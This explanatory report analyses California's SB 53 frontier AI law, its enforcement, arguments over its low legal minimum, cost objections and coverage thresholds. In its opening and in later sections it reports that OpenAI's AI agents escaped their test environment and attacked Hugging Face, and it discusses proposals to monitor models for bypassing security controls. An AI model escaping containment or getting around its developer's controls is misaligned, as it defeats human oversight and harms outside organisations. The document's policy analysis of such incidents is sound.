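California's main investigation of a frontier developer concerns OpenAI, whose AI agents escaped their test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face. Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

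The next day, Bonta said his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic and called the work a top priority (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). Both companies are early adopters with detailed frameworks.

The incident also exposed a limit of SB 53. State officials said the attack did not meet the Act's threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Act's critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model that gets around its developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face caused no serious damage. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the stricter SB 1047 instead.

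Even if the Act does not require a company to report an incident, California can penalise the company for not following its own framework, including any promises about models it uses internally. The subpoena could produce evidence about whether the company followed its framework, but the state has not announced any finding.

The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. By early December it had announced no fines, and its publicly reported inquiries concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not late adopters. Grok 4.5 was not yet available in the EU when it launched in July, according to Axios, which gave no reason. Such a delay gives a company more time to complete the report the Code requires before a model enters the European market.

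The absence of penalties is weak evidence that companies are complying. SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months, investigations are often confidential, and the vaguest frameworks give outsiders few grounds for complaint.

### What will become public in 2027 and 2028

Some of this information will start to appear in 2027. California's Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing yearly summaries of critical safety incidents by January 1, and the attorney general will begin yearly reports based on whistleblower disclosures. Both will be anonymised, so readers may learn that a problem occurred but not which company was responsible. An escape like the one in July might not appear in the incident summary, because the July escape did not meet the threshold.

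Whistleblowers may be the best source on companies with vague frameworks, since employees can know about internal limits that the public cannot see. xAI's June framework no longer includes the passage on anonymous reports of breaches, but the company still has a duty to take such reports. According to the National Law Review guide, SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to have an anonymous internal channel for reporting safety concerns.

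New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's list of companies that have filed disclosure statements will show which late adopters accept that the law covers them. The law's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" could also give officials a stronger basis for challenging a framework that mentions thresholds but states none.

California has not yet decided how closely it will check what companies tell it. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a law under which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies verify their claims. It concludes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

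Illinois's independent audits, which begin in 2028, should provide the most direct evidence of whether companies follow their frameworks. An auditor with access to xAI's unredacted documents could check whether the thresholds in the Grok 4.6 card exist and whether the company applied them. An auditor could also check whether Meta tested its safeguards before lowering a model's risk rating. But if a company says in its framework only that it "may" run a test, an auditor would have to accept the company's decision not to run it.

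## Arguments over what a low legal minimum achieves

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company decides how strict its framework is. Supporters argue that even this low minimum changes companies' incentives and gives the state something to enforce. Some critics think the Act requires too little, while others fear it encourages the most careful companies to promise less. Still others object to its cost or to the developers it leaves out.

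### The case for a minimum

Without a legal duty, a developer can gain by publishing no safety framework, because outsiders cannot then accuse it of ignoring its own thresholds. OpenAI faced that accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Anthropic (2025) made a related argument when it endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three weeks before the bill became law. It warned that developers of increasingly powerful models might otherwise "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. If every large developer had to disclose its practices, none would be at a competitive disadvantage for doing so. State Senator Wiener's office also said the bill would create a level playing field by writing voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic had something to gain, because it already had a framework and the duty would burden it less than it would a rival without one.

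In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) expect disclosure to start a "race to the top". They argue that if companies disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, a company that does less than its competitors will stand out and attract scrutiny. The report cites a 2024 index in which 14 major developers scored on average 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about how they reduced them. Governor Newsom commissioned the report after vetoing SB 1047, and lawmakers drew on it for SB 53.

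That argument depends on verification as well as disclosure, but lawmakers removed independent audits from SB 53 before passing it. Readers can therefore compare companies' promises much more easily than their conduct. A company can also avoid standing out by being vague. xAI's June 2026 framework, for example, has no numerical limit to compare with Meta's.

The duty has not visibly led any company to publish its first framework, since the developers that published new frameworks in 2026 all had one already. It may do more to keep those frameworks public. A large frontier developer must now keep a framework in place and justify any material change within 30 days, whereas it could once have deleted a voluntary one without explanation. This would matter most if the company came under financial pressure or changed its leadership. But xAI removed both of its numerical limits and gave no reasons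 in the new text, so the Act may be better at keeping frameworks in place than at preserving their contents.

A written framework also gives the attorney general a text to enforce. The state can compare a company's conduct with its promises without waiting for someone to be hurt.

The same text helps employees who report problems. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. Many whistleblower protections cover only reports of illegal conduct, so an employee who reported the release might have had no protection. SB 53 makes it a violation for a large frontier developer to break its framework, and it protects staff responsible for critical safety risks if they report a violation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers removed contractors from this protection, so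 it does not cover an outside tester who finds the same problem.

### Whether the minimum is too low

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. It identifies four gaps:

- Nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments. The state has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.
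- The commitments do not have to be good enough. In ARI's example, a company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it does not consider them important.
- A federal copy of the Act would be hard to update. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, but Congress can take years to change a law even when most members agree.
- The government has no emergency powers. If a company finds that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 does not require it to reduce that risk.

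The second gap exists under the legislative committee's reading of the Act, although no company has yet published a framework as minimal as ARI's example. The fourth gap is slightly overstated, because a company would have to keep any promise in its framework to reduce such a risk, though it could choose not to make one.

New York has since replaced ARI's preferred alternative, an earlier version of the RAISE Act, with one modelled on SB 53. Illinois will partly fill the first gap in 2028, when its audits begin.

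Wiener, by contrast, said in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The disagreement matters most if Congress overrides state laws, because a federal copy of SB 53 would then turn California's minimum into a national maximum, and Illinois could lose its audits.

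Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project also called the minimum low when he told Nolan that OpenAI had failed to meet it. Although a low minimum gives the public little protection, a company has few excuses for missing it.

Even so, officials may find it hard to tell whether developers are complying. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on August 10, 2026, that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Pho reported for Mission Local.

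### Gathering evidence before tightening the rules

Defenders of SB 53 reply that lawmakers did not intend it to be final. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues write that governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Scott Singer, the lead writer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, so this defence comes partly from someone who helped shape SB 53's approach.

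Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a similar concern about the stricter SB 1047. He said that precise tests written into law would quickly go out of date, according to KQED. Anthropic still wanted later rules to require more detail about companies' tests and safeguards, and to let regulators update the requirements.

The hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a serious problem for the evidence-first argument. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it, even though it was the kind of event that should inform later rules. The public learned of it from OpenAI and from outside researchers whom the company chose to admit. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the researchers to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

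Lawmakers helped create this gap in 2025 by limiting several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Soon afterwards, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) warned in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the high bar for reporting might make it harder for governments to address future harms.

SB 53's yearly review is also a limited means of tightening the law later. It considers only which developers the law covers, not what their frameworks should contain, and only the legislature can change either.

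### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On August 21, 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI company to call for changes to the Act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

OpenAI proposed adding two requirements. Developers would have to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not bypass the developer's own controls.

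Unlike the existing duty to publish a framework, a monitoring duty would require a late adopter such as xAI to carry out the monitoring, not just describe whatever approach it preferred. But the proposal would not make any company state a capability threshold or a condition for stopping development. OpenAI went further in September and backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

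OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, says the cost of extra staff and monitoring could create a "moat" around established companies, though he accepts that the protections might be necessary anyway. OpenAI says its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In 2025 it warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

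The argument that the new duties would protect large developers from competition is weaker while SB 53 keeps its revenue test. If the duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, a small start-up would not have to pay to comply. The duties could still burden a company that had just passed the limit and was competing with much larger ones.

### Whether a low minimum pulls leaders down

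SB 53 penalises companies for breaking promises but not for failing to make them, so it could lead careful companies to promise less. A company may also find it easier to defend a weaker policy once it can say the policy meets the law.

Anthropic's policy is the clearest example that could support this argument. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, the company dropped its original promise to pause.

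The timing alone does not show that SB 53 caused the change, because competition and the abilities of AI models were changing in the same months. All three early adopters also operate in California, so there is no similar company outside the law's reach to compare them with. And xAI had weakened its commitments before the Act existed.

Fear of fines is a poor explanation for why Anthropic removed its pause promise. The promise was in its voluntary policy, not in the separate document it wrote for California, so removing it did little to reduce the risk of a penalty. The policy still includes regular Risk Reports and some outside reviews, neither of which SB 53 requires. A company that wanted to do only the legal minimum would have little reason to keep them.

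Anthropic's stated reason is that if it paused alone, less careful competitors would set the pace. A company has an interest in blaming its rivals, so this explanation also calls for caution. But it fits the policy's wording, since both remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors do.

If Anthropic's explanation is right, the legal minimum was too low to keep the company from lowering its standards, but did not cause it to lower them. SB 53 does not require any competitor to have adequate safeguards, so Anthropic could not count on others to slow down if it did. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web made a similar point about voluntary pauses: "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

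OpenAI has called for shared standards that include when development should slow or stop. A binding rule like this would weaken Anthropic's reason for not promising to pause alone. SB 53 could not have held Anthropic to its original promise to pause, even if that promise had been in its compliance framework, because the company would only have had to publish the change and justify it.

### Cost and missed developers

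Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, objects to disclosure laws because of their cost. Axios (2025) reported that in April 2025 the firm called the burden on start-ups "extraordinarily expensive", partly because companies could face penalties for sharing wrong information. The firm was responding to a range of state and federal proposals, and SB 53 did not yet include a duty to publish a framework.

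The firm's later objections concern state laws as a group. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written for the firm, argues that differing state rules make it harder for start-ups to compete with richer companies. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) says that Congress should govern the national AI market, while states should police harmful uses within their borders.

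The cost objection to California's framework duty, as passed, is weak. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue does not need a framework, and the three states' laws share most of their wording. Bommasani and colleagues say companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use. xAI added only about 200 words to its framework for SB 53.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that SB 53 could impose a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. But $1 million is the maximum fine, so a minor error should cost much less.

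The duty is cheap to meet partly because it requires so little. A higher minimum that required independent audits and constant monitoring would cost more, so the objection about cost would be stronger against it.

The same business groups also argued that the Act covered too few developers. They wanted it to "focus on model risk, not developer size" and pointed to DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. Newsom had given a similar warning when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that DeepSeek's models fell below SB 53's compute threshold in 2025, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

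The revenue test that answers Andreessen Horowitz's objection therefore strengthens this one. Lawmakers chose to protect smaller companies, and widened the gap by raising the revenue limit before passing the bill.

In a discussion of SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued that a fixed compute limit would soon cover many start-ups because computing costs were falling and algorithms were improving. But these trends have opposite effects on who is covered. Cheaper computing lets more companies afford 10^26 operations, while better algorithms let a company build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay below the limit.

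For example, suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A level of ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take this many in two years:

10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

That is about a ninth of the American limit and just above the European one. After three years the figure would be about 3.7 × 10^24, below both limits.

### Alternatives to the current thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues compare thresholds partly by when a developer can know the result, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The table applies these criteria to the main alternatives.

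| Test | Example | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute limit | 10^25 operations, as in the EU | Before training | Still misses efficient models, and covers some that pose little risk |
| Spending on training | $100 million, in SB 1047 | Before training | Misses cheap models; costs are private and hard to compare |
| Dangerous capabilities | A score on finding software vulnerabilities | After training | Needs tests that people trust |
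| Number of users | 10,000 registered business users, one factor in the EU | After release | Developers of open models may not know their users |
| Designation by a regulator | The EU's AI Office | When the regulator decides | Less predictable, and needs expert staff |

If California adopted the EU's compute limit, its law would probably cover Mistral Large 4 but not DeepSeek-V3. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue would still not need a framework unless lawmakers changed the revenue test too.

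A spending test would do even less to reach efficient developers, because it would miss companies that train capable models cheaply. SB 1047 combined it with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and a model had to exceed both.

Capability tests best fit the purpose of a safety law because they measure what a model can do. Outsiders can repeat many of them once a model is public. But a developer learns the results only after training, too late for any duty that should apply before training, and a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

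A regulator with the power to designate developers could act on several kinds of evidence at once. The EU's AI Office can consider a model's size, training data, test results and number of users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that the compute limit misses. ARI wants a federal agency to be able to change which models and developers a law covers. An early version of SB 53 would have given California's attorney general a similar power.

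The tests for coverage can also be combined. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone and suggest that it may work best as a first filter. California could, for instance, require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations to report the results of a few standard evaluations, and require a framework only if the model scored above a set level or a regulator designated it. This would cover capable models from smaller companies, while developers of less dangerous models would pay only for the evaluations.

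Such a system would still need someone other than the developer to decide who is covered. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York to warn that many companies may conclude a law does not apply to them if they make that decision themselves.
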